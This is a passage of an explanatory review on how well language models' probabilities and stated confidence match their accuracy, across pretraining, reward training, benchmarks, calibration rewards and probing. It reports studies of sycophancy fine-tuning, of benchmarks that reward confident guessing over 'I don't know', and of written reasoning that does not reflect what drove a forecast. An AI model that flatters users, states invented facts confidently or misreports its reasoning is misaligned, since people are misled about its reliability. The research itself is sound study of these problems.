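Nakkiran and colleagues also tested this requirement by checking whether models could learn to predict their own answers. They collected 50 answers to each school problem in each of the three styles from five Qwen2.5 base models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They then trained a LoRA adapter, a small add-on to the network, to give the final answers straight from the question. For the reasoning style, the adapter had to skip the reasoning and give the number the model would have reached. They measured how far the adapter's distribution of answers was from the model's own on 2,000 new problems.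 Models whose answers were harder to predict tended to have larger calibration errors.

This evidence is modest, since it covers only 15 combinations of model and style, all on one set of problems. Most of the cases with bad predictions and bad calibration involved reasoning, so the correlation largely repeats the contrast already described. The more informative case is the exception, in which the smallest model answered in full sentences without reasoning and did badly on both measures, as one would expect from the theory.

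### Calibration to text

Log loss compares the network's predictions with what people wrote, whether or not it is true. Suppose, for illustration, that 80% of the pages that discuss how far away the Great Wall of China is visible falsely say that it can be seen from the Moon. A network that predicts those pages as well as possible will give that claim a probability of 0.8. This probability matches the text, but a reader who takes it as the chance that the claim is true will be badly misled, and training on more text of the same kind would not fix the problem.

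Disagreement among writers can also make a model underconfident. If 70% of pages give the right answer on each of a hundred questions, a model that matches the pages will assign each right answer a probability of 0.7. Its most likely answer will be right on all hundred questions.

Base models are often calibrated about the world, which is puzzling because they imitate people, and people are badly calibrated. A commenter on Dynomight's *are language models good at making predictions* raised this puzzle about GPT-4. Part of the explanation is that token probabilities follow how often people give each answer, not how confident they sound. The kind of text also matters. After an exam question and the word "Answer", the next words usually come from an answer key, and answer keys are mostly right, so predicting the text is nearly the same as predicting the truth. Researchers mostly test base models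 with prompts of this kind, often after several correctly solved examples, so their results probably show calibration at its best.

TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, can help distinguish calibration to the truth from calibration to popular opinion. Nakkiran and colleagues expect their theory not to apply there, because such questions are not typical of the text that models learn from. OpenAI reported that GPT-4's base model was only slightly better than the older GPT-3.5 at choosing the true answers. But Kadavath and colleagues found that large base models were well calibrated on TruthfulQA when the prompt included lettered answer options. Because a list of options resembles an exam, it may lead the model to predict what an answer key would contain rather than what people commonly say. If so, the prompt could affect whether the same model is calibrated to the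 truth or to popular opinion.

### Errors that a calibrated model must make

A calibrated base model will write falsehoods even if its training text contains none. Kalai and Vempala proved this for arbitrary facts, their term for facts that no rule determines. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) gives the publication date of Stephen King's novel *The Shining* as an example. A model can learn from examples how to compare two numbers it has never seen, but it can't work out that *The Shining* was published in 1977.

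Suppose a training set has 1,000 statements of people's birthdays, and 200 of them are about people whose birthdays it gives only once. A method due to Alan Turing, which I. J. Good published in 1953, uses that 20% to estimate how much is missing. If one drew more statements from the same source, about 20% would be about people whose birthdays the training set doesn't contain. A model that matches the distribution of text will therefore write about such people about 20% of the time. It has no way to know their birthdays, and a guess among 365 dates is nearly always wrong, so close to 20% of its birthday statements will be false. In outline, Kalai and Vempala's result is

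rate of false statements ≥ share of facts seen exactly once − miscalibration − small corrections

A model can avoid the bound by being miscalibrated. For example, a model that only repeats sentences from an accurate training set never writes a falsehood, but it assigns zero probability to the 20% of statements that are new. Its miscalibration is therefore at least 0.2, and the bound no longer implies any falsehoods.

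Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extend the result to models that answer questions and may say "I don't know". In their simplified setting, each question has one right answer, chosen at random, and the following holds with a probability of at least 99%:

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here N is the number of training examples, s is the share of them whose question appears with an answer exactly once, E is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, and δ is the miscalibration. For birthdays, E is 364. With a billion examples and s at 0.2, the two middle terms come to about 0.01, so the error rate is at least 0.19 minus δ. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated model whose error rate is no higher than about s, so the bound can't be raised much.

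The δ in this formula is a weak measure of miscalibration. For the responses to which the model gives more than a certain probability, δ is the difference between their total share of the model's output and their total share of real text. If the shares differ, multiplying the probabilities of all those responses by some single factor and rescaling would reduce the log loss. Pretraining therefore tends to make δ small, for the same reason that it corrects a model that is 70% confident but right 60% of the time.

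*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general version, which relates a model's errors in writing statements to errors in judging whether statements are valid. The judging test uses equal numbers of valid statements and random errors, and it classifies a statement as valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability. Apart from small corrections and δ, the model's error rate when writing is at least twice the test's error rate. Both rates are low for spelling because it follows patterns that a model can learn, whereas both are high for unseen birthdays because they follow no pattern.

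These unavoidable errors need not involve overconfidence. If the network gives each of 365 dates a probability of about 0.3%, each date will be right about 0.3% of the time, which is perfect calibration. The program still has to pick a date, and the resulting sentence looks like one about a well-known birthday. Repeated sampling would show that the date was a guess. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a post-trained model, for Kalai's birthday three times, and it gave three different dates, all wrong.

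Kalai and colleagues stress that such errors are inevitable only for base models. A program that looks up answers in a database, does arithmetic with a calculator and otherwise says "I don't know" would make none. They conclude in their 2026 paper that a well-aligned model should be poorly calibrated, where "calibrated" refers to how well the model matches the distribution of text. A model that always says "I don't know" about obscure birthdays no longer matches the text, but the confidence it gives for its other answers could still agree perfectly with its accuracy on them.

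The bound is a poor way to forecast a particular model's error rate. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) tried to measure how strongly facts seen once and miscalibration each affect the rate of false statements. The strength varied so much between models and data sets that the paper relies only on the general relationship. The bound also doesn't explain some well-known errors, such as invented references. Article titles usually appear in several places, such as publication lists and university websites, so Kalai and Vempala see no statistical need for models to invent references. They suggest limited model capacity as one possible cause.

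### Architecture, scale and data

In 2017 Guo and colleagues found that the image classifiers of the time were poorly calibrated, although earlier, much smaller networks had been well calibrated. Size alone does not make networks overconfident, since later image classifiers and base language models are often well calibrated. Błasiok and colleagues attribute the difference to training. Developers trained the poorly calibrated classifiers on small data sets until the classifiers got every training example right. By then, reducing the loss on training examples no longer reliably reduced the loss on new examples, which is the only loss that bears on calibration.

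Large language models usually see most of their training text only once, so each passage is new when the network predicts it. Nakkiran and colleagues add that developers of language models watch the loss on fresh text and stop training before it rises, whereas developers of classifiers often watched only the error rate and let the loss get worse.

The network's architecture must be able to compute the correction, which logistic regression can't do. Architecture also limits what a calibrated model can get right. A trigram model completing "She lost it and was completely out of" uses only the words "out of", so it can't distinguish whether "her mind" or "his mind" should follow. Kalai and colleagues prove that it will be wrong at least half the time if "She" and "He" are equally common, but their bound for arbitrary facts applies to any architecture. The language models in these experiments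 are too similar in design to show whether another kind of network would be better calibrated.

The evidence that calibration improves with scale is mixed. Kadavath and colleagues found that larger models were better calibrated on questions with lettered options. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) found that medical exam answers that GPT-4 gave an average probability of 0.96 were right 93% of the time, compared with 55% for GPT-3.5 at a similar probability. The paper suggested that calibration may improve with scale, but the two models differed in more than size, and OpenAI did not disclose how large GPT-4 was.

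Nakkiran and colleagues used accuracy as a stand-in for scale because developers often don't publish training details. They found no correlation between accuracy and calibration error among base models that answered without reasoning. The two findings can both be true because they concern different probabilities. To choose a letter, a model must connect each letter with its option, which small models may do badly. But small models may already be able to predict which short answers they are likely to give.

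More training text helps a model learn facts that appear repeatedly, which is why models rarely get the capitals of countries wrong. It does not necessarily reduce the share of facts that appear only once. Kalai and Vempala point out that in many kinds of data this share stays about the same as the collection grows, because new text introduces obscure people and events as well as repeating famous ones. Developers also remove duplicate pages before training, which can leave a fact with a single mention. A much larger base model could therefore give far more birthdays correctly and still make up about the same proportion of those it writes.

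## How later training distorts calibration and how it can be repaired

Log loss keeps a base model's probabilities close to frequencies, but developers then train the model further to turn it into an assistant. Some of this later training still uses log loss, on example replies. Much of the rest is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies, a program gives each reply a reward, and training makes highly rewarded replies more likely. The reward may come from checking the answer or from a second model, called a reward model, that predicts which replies people prefer. Reinforcement learning usually improves the answers, but it doesn't train the model to keep its probabilities close to frequencies.

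### What a reward does to probabilities

Suppose that on some type of question the model can narrow the answer down to A, which is right 60% of the time, or B, which is right 40% of the time. Let q be the probability it gives A. Log loss is lowest when q is 0.6. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the expected reward is

0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q

The expected reward keeps rising until q, the probability of answering A, reaches 1. The model that earns the most reward therefore always answers A, so its token probability and sampled agreement are both 1, although it is right only 60% of the time.

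Developers often subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, which softens the effect. With the usual penalty, the best policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(average reward / penalty weight). If the weight is 0.1, the odds on A rise from 1.5 to about 11, so q ends at 0.92 instead of 1, which is still far above 0.6.

A model rewarded only for correct answers gets the same reward whether it follows an answer with "60%" or "99%", so the reward does not correct miscalibrated stated confidence. Rewards for preferred replies can make the miscalibration worse. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* cites a finding by Jixuan Leng and colleagues that reward models often give higher scores to confident replies, whether or not those replies are right.

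None of this proves that reward training must ruin calibration, so researchers have to test actual models.

### Which stage does the damage

Nakkiran and colleagues compared three 7-billion-parameter Mistral models, which helps to separate the effects of the training stages. The base model and the version trained further on example replies were better calibrated than the third model, which had also gone through direct preference optimization (DPO) and was significantly miscalibrated. DPO uses pairs of replies and raises the probability of the preferred reply relative to the rejected one.

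The last two models differ only by the preference stage, so that stage is the likely cause. But it introduced both new data and a new objective, so either could be responsible, and the evidence comes from one lineage of small models.

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* made a broader comparison between the base and post-trained versions of six models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. It used the probabilities that each version gave to the four lettered options on MMLU. Earlier work had tested post-trained models only with the chat template, the markers that separate a user's messages from the model's replies, so the template itself might have caused the miscalibration. The paper therefore tested the post-trained versions both with and without it.

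The template accounted for only a small part of the increase in expected calibration error (ECE), which averaged 0.06 for the base models, 0.19 for the post-trained models without the template and 0.22 with it. The increase varied widely between models. Without the template, post-training raised ECE from 0.06 to 0.38 for the smaller Gemma model, but only from 0.06 to 0.08 for the larger Llama. Accuracy rose by 3.7 percentage points on average. Higher accuracy tends to lower ECE in an overconfident model, so the comparison probably understates how much more overconfident the models became. It doesn't show which part of post-training was responsible, because the developers had combined several.

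### More confidence in its own answers

The same paper then tested whether a model's confidence in an answer depends on who appears to have given it. The researchers placed each of the four options in turn in either the model's own earlier message or the user's message, and asked the model how likely that option was to be right. The answers were the same in both conditions, so a model whose confidence depended only on the answer would report the same confidence in both.

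All six models were more confident when the answer appeared to be their own. The average difference was 16 percentage points for P(True), 18 for stated percentages and 27 for a seven-step scale from "very low" to "very high". For stated percentages, the difference ranged from 1.5 points in the larger Llama to 35 in the larger Qwen.

The remedy is to present the model's answer as the user's before asking for a confidence figure. This needs no retraining, and it lowered ECE by 10 to 26 points on average, depending on the method. But the test favors this remedy because three of the four options are always wrong, so anything that lowers confidence in every option will help. In normal use, people ask only about the answer the model chose, which is right far more often, so the gain may be smaller.

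Post-trained models are known for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when the users are wrong. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (Sahoo, 2026) tested whether training a model to be sycophantic also damages its calibration. It compared the unmodified Qwen3-8B with two retrained versions. One was trained on 3,000 trivia questions with correct answers. The other went through 750 steps of reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for agreeing with a planted wrong answer, −1 for contradicting it, and 0.2 for hedging, plus a bonus of up to 0.5 for confident wording.

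On 1,000 MMLU questions, ECE was 0.097 for the unmodified model, 0.099 after the trivia training and 0.103 after the sycophantic training. The sycophantic model's differences from the unmodified model (p = 0.38) and the trivia-trained model (p = 0.41) could easily be chance, so the paper's title overstates its results. The training may have been too weak. Before it began, the model corrected the planted answer in two of three sampled prompts. The test also measured letter probabilities on exam questions, so it may have missed a change that appears only when a user pushes a wrong answer.

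### Tests that reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues partly blame the tests that developers try to do well on. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one or for "I don't know". An answer with probability p of being right therefore has an expected score of p, so any chance of being right makes guessing the better choice. Guessing a stranger's birthday, for example, earns 1/365 of a point on average. Of two models with the same knowledge, one that always guesses will score higher than one that answers "I don't know" when it is unsure.

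Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, though possibly less than for a fair reply containing made-up facts. They argue that adding a few tests for made-up facts won't help much while the main tests keep rewarding guesses. Giving the model a search engine doesn't remove the incentive either, because the tests still reward guessing whenever the search fails.

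Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in the instructions for each question. A right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t). The expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Multiplying by 1 − t gives p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p − t, so the expected score for answering is positive only if p is greater than t. The penalty is 1 at a threshold of 0.5, 3 at 0.75, and 9 at 0.9. At 0.75, an answer with an 80% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points, while one with a 70% chance has an expected score of 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2. (The paper prints the penalty at 0.75 as 2, which would make the expected score positive above 67%.)

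Some school exams already penalize wrong answers, and earlier tests of language models did too. Kalai and colleagues add that tests should state the confidence threshold t above which a model should answer, and that mainstream benchmarks should adopt this practice. If a test doesn't state its penalty, a model that answers less readily can look better under some penalties and one that answers more readily under others, so the choice between them is arbitrary. With a stated threshold, one model can do best at every setting by answering exactly when its chance of being right exceeds t. They call this behavioral calibration. A tester can check it by varying t and counting right and wrong answers, without asking the model to report a probability.

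It is hard to measure how much benchmarks cause overconfidence, but developers have published little that would counteract it. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, looked at the public reports for nine model releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. None reported calibration, although the GPT-4 report had. They want every leaderboard to show a calibration score beside accuracy, which most benchmarks could do immediately because they already judge each answer right or wrong.

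### A reward for honest figures

Thresholds can also lead to a training reward. Suppose a test uses every threshold between 0 and 1 equally often, and multiplies all scores by 1 − t to keep the penalties below 1. A model that answers whenever t is below its confidence c then averages c − c²/2 on questions it gets right and −c²/2 on those it gets wrong. This is exactly half the reward that Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, arrived at by another route. Theirs is correctness minus the squared error of the stated confidence:

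reward = z − (c − z)²

where z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected squared error is (c − p)² + p(1 − p), so the expected reward is

p − (c − p)² − p(1 − p) = p² − (c − p)²

If an answer has a 0.7 chance of being right, a model that states 0.7 gets an expected reward of 0.49, while one that states 1.0 gets 0.40. A model that honestly states its chance of being right, p, always gets an expected reward of p². Because p² grows with p, the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

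The correctness term is essential. If the reward were only the negative squared error, an answer with an honest confidence of 0.7 would earn −0.21 on average, and a model could earn the maximum of 0 by giving a deliberately absurd answer with a confidence of 0. Not every proper score can replace the squared error. With the logarithmic score, even with the correctness term, an answer with an honest confidence of 0.5 would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, so the absurd answer would again earn more. Damani and colleagues prove that the method works for bounded proper scores, but the logarithmic score is unbounded.

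They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a base model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, each of which requires combining facts from two paragraphs. In two thirds of the questions, they removed one or both of those paragraphs so that the model would often have good reason to be unsure. The model reasoned, answered, analyzed its own uncertainty in writing and then stated its confidence as a number. The comparison model was rewarded only for correctness.

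| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy on six other sets | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness minus squared error | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The model rewarded for correctness alone had an accuracy of 0.63 and an ECE of 0.37. These add up to 1, so it must have stated close to 100% confidence almost every time. Its ECE on HotpotQA was lower than the base model's only because more of its answers were right. On the other six datasets, where accuracy barely changed, the extra confidence made ECE worse.

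Most of the improvement came from the reward rather than the written analysis. When the researchers told the calibrated model to skip the analysis, its ECE on HotpotQA rose only to 0.09. When they asked the correctness-only model to write one, its ECE fell only to 0.34.

### Training the figure directly

Reinforcement learning adjusts a model using only the figures it happens to write. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, avoid this by looking at the probability the network gives to every figure from 0 to 100 after its answer. Their loss is the squared error of each figure, weighted by the probability of writing it:

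loss = sum over figures i of (probability of writing i) × (z − i/100)²

Like the expected reward in the example with A and B, this is linear in the probabilities, so the best policy again puts all the probability on one option. That does no harm here, because the option is the whole-number percentage closest to the model's chance of being right. A model with a 66.7% chance of being right should always write "67%".

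Li and colleagues trained three post-trained models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on 2,000 HotpotQA questions, which took about four minutes on four graphics processors. ECE on HotpotQA fell from 0.48 to 0.04 for Llama but only from 0.63 to 0.42 for Qwen, so a loss with the right optimum doesn't guarantee that training will reach it. On four question sets the models hadn't trained on, average ECE fell from 0.23 to 0.13 for Llama, from 0.31 to 0.25 for Qwen and from 0.38 to 0.21 for Ministral. On school mathematics, Qwen's ECE stayed at 0.13, although its AUROC rose from 0.51 to 0.58.

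The trained Llama model could also rate another model's answers. Its estimates of how likely GPT-4o's answers were to be correct had an average ECE of 0.10, compared with 0.16 for GPT-4o's own estimates. The better estimates would help a user, but they come from Llama, so they don't show that GPT-4o became better at reporting its confidence.

### How calibration training fails

A model's habits before training limit what a calibration reward can do. Wang and colleagues found that models mostly write a few high figures, and they prove that this slows learning, because the push that training gives to a figure is proportional to how often the model already writes it. If a model should write 50% but writes 95% on 98 of 100 occasions and 50% on the other two, the push toward 50% is about one thirteenth of what it would be if the model wrote the two figures equally often.

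When Qwen3-8B was trained with Damani and colleagues' reward, ECE fell during training but AUROC did not rise. The model shifted among a few confidence values it used often until its average confidence looked right, but it did not learn which of its answers were wrong. It also didn't lower its confidence enough on harder problems. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on MinervaMath than on the easier Math500, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. The failure was only partial, since the model's AUROC over eight mathematics sets was 0.82 after training, compared with 0.72 before.

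Their remedy, CalibSFT, first trains the model to report better-calibrated probabilities. For each question, they sample 50 replies and set each reply's target probability halfway between the share of the 50 that were right and that reply's own score (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If 30 are right, the right replies get a target of 0.8 and the wrong ones 0.3, so the average across all 50 is still 0.6. They then pick equal numbers of replies for every target, so that the model trains on low probabilities as often as high ones. They train it on the target probabilities for all these replies, but on the reasoning from only the correct ones.

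When training started from this model, the same calibration reward produced an ECE of 0.09 instead of 0.14 on the mathematics sets, and 0.18 instead of 0.31 on eight sets of general questions. Four other calibration rewards also gave lower ECE and higher AUROC from this starting point. The preparation wasn't enough on its own, since it lowered AUROC on the general questions from 0.66 to 0.61.

Training can also go badly wrong because of how the reward is defined. *Learning a calibrated decision head from logged bandit feedback* (Yuan, 2026) studied small models that choose from a list of options and report the probability of the chosen option as their confidence. A reward that seems natural, 1 minus the squared error of that probability, can train these models to choose wrong options. If the right option has probability 0.6 and two wrong ones have 0.3 and 0.1, choosing the right option earns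 1 − 0.4² = 0.84, while the wrong ones earn 0.91 and 0.99. Reinforcement learning then favors the least likely wrong option, because a wrong choice made at low confidence has a small squared error. In one run this cut accuracy from 63.6% to 11.1%.

Damani and colleagues' reward avoids this problem because it has a separate term for correctness and the model writes its confidence separately from its answer. Yuan avoided it by treating the squared error as a loss and adjusting the probability directly, as ordinary training does.

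Yuan also reports a finding by Bereket and Leskovec about GRPO, a common algorithm that samples a group of replies to each question and compares their rewards. GRPO usually divides the differences in reward by their standard deviation, which pushes forecasts toward 0 and 1. This is probably because a proper score depends on the size of each correction. For an event that happens 70% of the time, a forecast of 0.7 is stable because each failure lowers it more than each success raises it, which offsets the greater number of successes. If the algorithm rescales every correction to the same size, the more frequent successes drive the forecast toward 1.

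### Whether a repair carries over to new questions

Calibration training works best on questions like those in the training data. Damani and colleagues' model had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.03 on HotpotQA and 0.21 on the other datasets, and they acknowledge that the error on unfamiliar questions is often still high. Yuan's models had an ECE of about 0.015 on familiar tasks and up to 0.22 on tasks with unfamiliar lists of options. On the unfamiliar tasks, none of the four feedback-based methods Yuan tried had a lower average ECE than ordinary log-loss training followed by a single temperature adjustment.

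A lower ECE on new questions would be weak evidence that a repair carries over, because a model that has merely become more cautious will also score better wherever it used to be overconfident. It helps to compare the model with a forecaster that knows only the overall accuracy. On Damani and colleagues' six other sets, such a forecaster would always report 0.56 and get a Brier score of 0.25. Their model did better, at 0.21, while a separate classifier they had trained to predict correctness did worse, at 0.27. Some of the model's advantage may come from giving lower probabilities on harder sets. Researchers need to measure AUROC within each new set to find out whether the model also tends to give its right answers higher probabilities than its wrong ones.

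Calibration on new questions is best tested with ones the model answers much less accurately than those it trained on. A model that has learned only how confident to be on average will stay about that confident, as Qwen3-8B largely did on MinervaMath. Wang and colleagues tested for this by correlating average confidence with accuracy across their eight general sets. The correlation was 0.51 with the calibration reward alone and 0.73 when CalibSFT came first. This is encouraging, but eight sets are few, and confidence can rise and fall with accuracy while being too high on all of them.

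Researchers also have to choose the prompt, the temperature and any correction before they see answers to the new questions. Otherwise they are recalibrating, which is much easier. Sahoo fitted a correction to the letter probabilities on 200 MMLU questions, and it cut ECE on 800 others by 40–64%. The sycophantic model's ECE fell to 0.042, lower than the unmodified model's 0.060.

When calibration doesn't carry over to a new area, recalibrating on results from that area is still a practical repair, provided they include the failures. Yuan simulated a system that sorts bank customers' queries and learns only whether each of its choices was right. Retraining on only the successes among 5,000 of these results, a common practice, left the model overconfident. Answers to which it assigned a probability of at least 95% were right 94.2% of the time. Training on the failures too raised that accuracy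 to 98.6%, but the share of answers that reached the 95% threshold fell from 91.6% to 74.3%.

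## Whether the stated figure reflects what the model has computed

When a model answers a question and then writes "85%", it may have computed something about its answer, such as how well the answer fits what it learned in training, and turned the result into a number. Or it may have written "85%" only because people often write such figures after similar answers. Good calibration doesn't show which of these happened, so researchers have looked inside the network and have changed the question, the answer or the wording to see what affects the figure.

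### Reading and changing the network's activity

A network represents each token as a list of several thousand numbers, which a few dozen layers update in turn. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. Researchers fit the weights on examples where they know the outcome, such as whether the model's answer was right. The weights define a direction in the space of possible lists, and the sum rises as a token's list moves in that direction.

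Steering changes the model's internal activity instead of just reading it. Researchers average the activity over cases where the model stated high confidence, subtract the average over cases where it stated low confidence, and add a multiple of the difference to the activity while the model is writing. If the stated figure rises and falls with the multiple, this difference in activity affects the figure and doesn't merely accompany it.

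Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, used both methods on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They gave each model problems without mentioning confidence, and trained a probe to predict how often the model would solve each problem in 50 attempts. The probe used only the model's internal activity at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's predictions correlated at 0.80 with the share of correct answers.

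A second probe predicted the figure the model stated when asked only for its confidence. The two probes' directions were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine below 0.04 in every layer. Miao and Ungar conclude that the model has information about its own accuracy but doesn't use it when stating a figure.

The low cosine is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because two directions picked at random among thousands of dimensions are also nearly perpendicular. A cosine near 0 shows only that the probes have no special relation. Perpendicular probes can even make the same predictions. If two numbers in the list always rise and fall together, a probe that reads only the first will agree with a probe that reads only the second, although their cosine is 0. Miao and Ungar partly answer this objection by comparing ten directions for each quantity, and the two sets were about as far apart as random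 sets. But when they computed the directions by averaging and subtracting, using the prompt that asked only for confidence, the cosine reached 0.26. The stated figure is probably loosely connected to accuracy.

The cosine fell as low as −0.63 when the prompt asked for both a rating and a solution. Miao and Ungar call this "reasoning contamination". But their prompt asks for the rating first, and they recorded the activity before the model wrote either part, so the instruction to solve the problem is a more likely cause than the reasoning.

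Steering had a large effect. On competition mathematics, adding the confidence direction raised Mistral's average stated confidence from 65% to 99%, and subtracting the same amount lowered it to 23%. Miao and Ungar then combined the two methods. For each problem, the probe estimated the model's chance of being right, and a program chose the steering strength that usually produces that figure. They report that this cut ECE by a factor of 4 to 7. Their table for the mathematics problems shows a wider range:

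| Model | ECE before steering | ECE after steering | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.149 | 0.037 | 4.0 times |
| Mistral-7B | 0.351 | 0.033 | 10.6 times |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.360 | 0.107 | 3.4 times |

The steered model writes roughly the probe's estimate, so a user would benefit about as much from a program that showed that estimate instead of the model's figure. The result shows that the model's activity contains useful information and that the stated figure is easy to change, but not that the model can use that information on its own.

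### Confidence stored before anyone asks for it

When a model is asked for a confidence figure after it answers, it could work out the figure then or use something it had already computed. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, found evidence that it mostly uses something already computed. They worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B, a model made by their employer, Google DeepMind.

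The experiments rely on the fact that a token's activity can depend on earlier tokens but not on later ones, so whatever the network computes at the line break just after the answer can't be a response to a later request. Steering at that line break changed the stated confidence, most strongly in layers 21 to 25, while steering at the next token had no effect. Steering at the final colon, just before the model states its confidence, worked best in layers 30 to 35.

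In the most informative experiment, the researchers replaced the activity at the line break in a high-confidence question with the activity from the same place in a low-confidence question. The model's stated confidence fell, although that question and its answer were unchanged. Swaps between two high-confidence questions caused no such drop. The activity at the line break therefore seems to carry a level of confidence and not just the content of the answer.

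How the information gets from the line break to the stated figure is less clear. With a short prompt, the researchers blocked the final colon from using information at the line break, and about 21% of the stated figures changed, compared with about 10% in a control. With a longer prompt, the same block had no effect, perhaps because the information could travel through the hundred or more tokens in between.

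This evidence counts against the idea that the model makes up a figure when asked. The stored signal also isn't a copy of the token probabilities. Six measures based on the answer's token probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the activity at the line break explained 38%. However, the average token probability was slightly better at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.75 compared with 0.71 for stated confidence.

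The stated figure may also leave out part of what the model has stored. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which models checked their answers and then corrected them. A model's activity at the line break helped predict which errors it would notice, even after accounting for its stated confidence. Unlike stated confidence or token probability, this activity also predicted which errors the model could correct.

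In models that reason at length, confidence may form even earlier. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, studied news-forecasting models trained by Eternis, a company that employs some of the researchers. When they forced a model to answer before reasoning, they could largely recover the answer and confidence it would have given afterwards. They also removed influential articles from the prompts. In 23% of the cases where this had a large effect on the forecast, the written reasoning didn't change to match, so a model's written reasoning is an unreliable guide to where its figure came from.

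### What a probe does and does not show

Sarfati and colleagues' probes were also much better calibrated than the forecasts the models stated. But a probe has an advantage in calibration because researchers fit it to thousands of answers already marked right or wrong. Stated confidence might also be well calibrated after the same fitting, so such results don't show that models compute better estimates of their reliability than they state. AUROC gives a fairer comparison because it depends only on how the figures rank the answers.

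A successful probe shows that a network's activity contains the information, but not that the network uses it. Kumaran and colleagues could predict whether Gemma's answers were right from its activity at several positions, yet steering at those positions had no effect on its stated confidence. The swap experiment is therefore better evidence than any probe about the source of the figure.

A probe may also measure only the difficulty of the question, and nothing about the answer. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) simulated a forecaster whose probability for each question was how often the model gets that question right, regardless of the answer it gave this time. When all levels of difficulty were equally common, this forecaster had an ECE of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83. Miao and Ungar's accuracy probe also can't take the answer into account, because it runs before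 the model gives one. To test whether a figure depends on the answer, researchers have to keep the question fixed and change the answer.

### Changing the answer

In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) traced which parts of the network raise confidence in wrong answers. They had two models with about 3 billion parameters answer questions and then rate their confidence from 0 to 99. When an answer was wrong, they replaced it with the right one and measured how much the network's preference for high ratings over low ones dropped. Where the drop was sharp, they traced it back through the network. Fewer than 0.6% of the connections they considered accounted for most of the effect, and removing those connections eliminated 74% to 79% of the preference for high ratings.

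A control experiment on one of the models tested whether these connections inflate confidence in falsehoods in particular. The model had wrongly given Henry Feilden's occupation as "architect". The researchers tried the right answer, "politician", as well as "priest", which is plausible but wrong, and "board game", which makes no sense. Across many questions, the right answer lowered the preference for high ratings by 8.5 on their scale, a plausible wrong answer by 7.7 and a nonsensical one by 8.7. These similar drops suggest that in these cases the model was responding to whether the answer was the one it had given, regardless of whether it was true.

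Zhao and colleagues selected cases where the right answer lowered confidence, so the finding covers only one kind of failure. In cases where the right answer raised confidence, the ten most important components were all different.

Steering the ten components cut ECE on trivia about obscure subjects from 0.49 to 0.11 in Qwen and from 0.57 to 0.02 in Llama. In Llama, however, the setting with an ECE of 0.02 had a worse Brier score (0.161) than a gentler setting (0.146), probably because the stronger steering made the figures worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. A standard two-parameter correction to the finished figures, fitted to questions with known answers, achieved a lower ECE still, 0.008.

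Without looking inside the network, Kim and Kang wrote an answer into the model's reply and let the model add only the probability. Right answers got probabilities 5.6 percentage points higher on average than plausible wrong ones. The two answers got the same probability in 46% of pairs, and the wrong answer got the higher one in 22%. On questions that a model had got wrong, it gave its own wrong answer about the same probability as the right one.

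Some of this is to be expected, because a model that doesn't know the answer has no basis for rating it above other answers. The figure also depends on the answer, since an answer taken from an unrelated question got only 18% on average. But the form of a right answer affected the figure more than it should. On trivia questions with several accepted names for the answer, the standard name got 11 points more than the first alternative listed. The models also used the standard name far more often in their own answers, so the figure may partly measure how familiar the wording is.

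### Changing the measurement

The text before an answer affects its token probability and how that probability compares with stated confidence. When Kim and Kang replaced the bare question with the prompt that had produced the answer, which of the two had the lower ECE changed in 8 of 20 combinations of model and question set. The token probability's average AUROC rose from 0.57 to 0.76 while stated confidence stayed at 0.70, so the choice of prompt determined which one ranked answers better on average.

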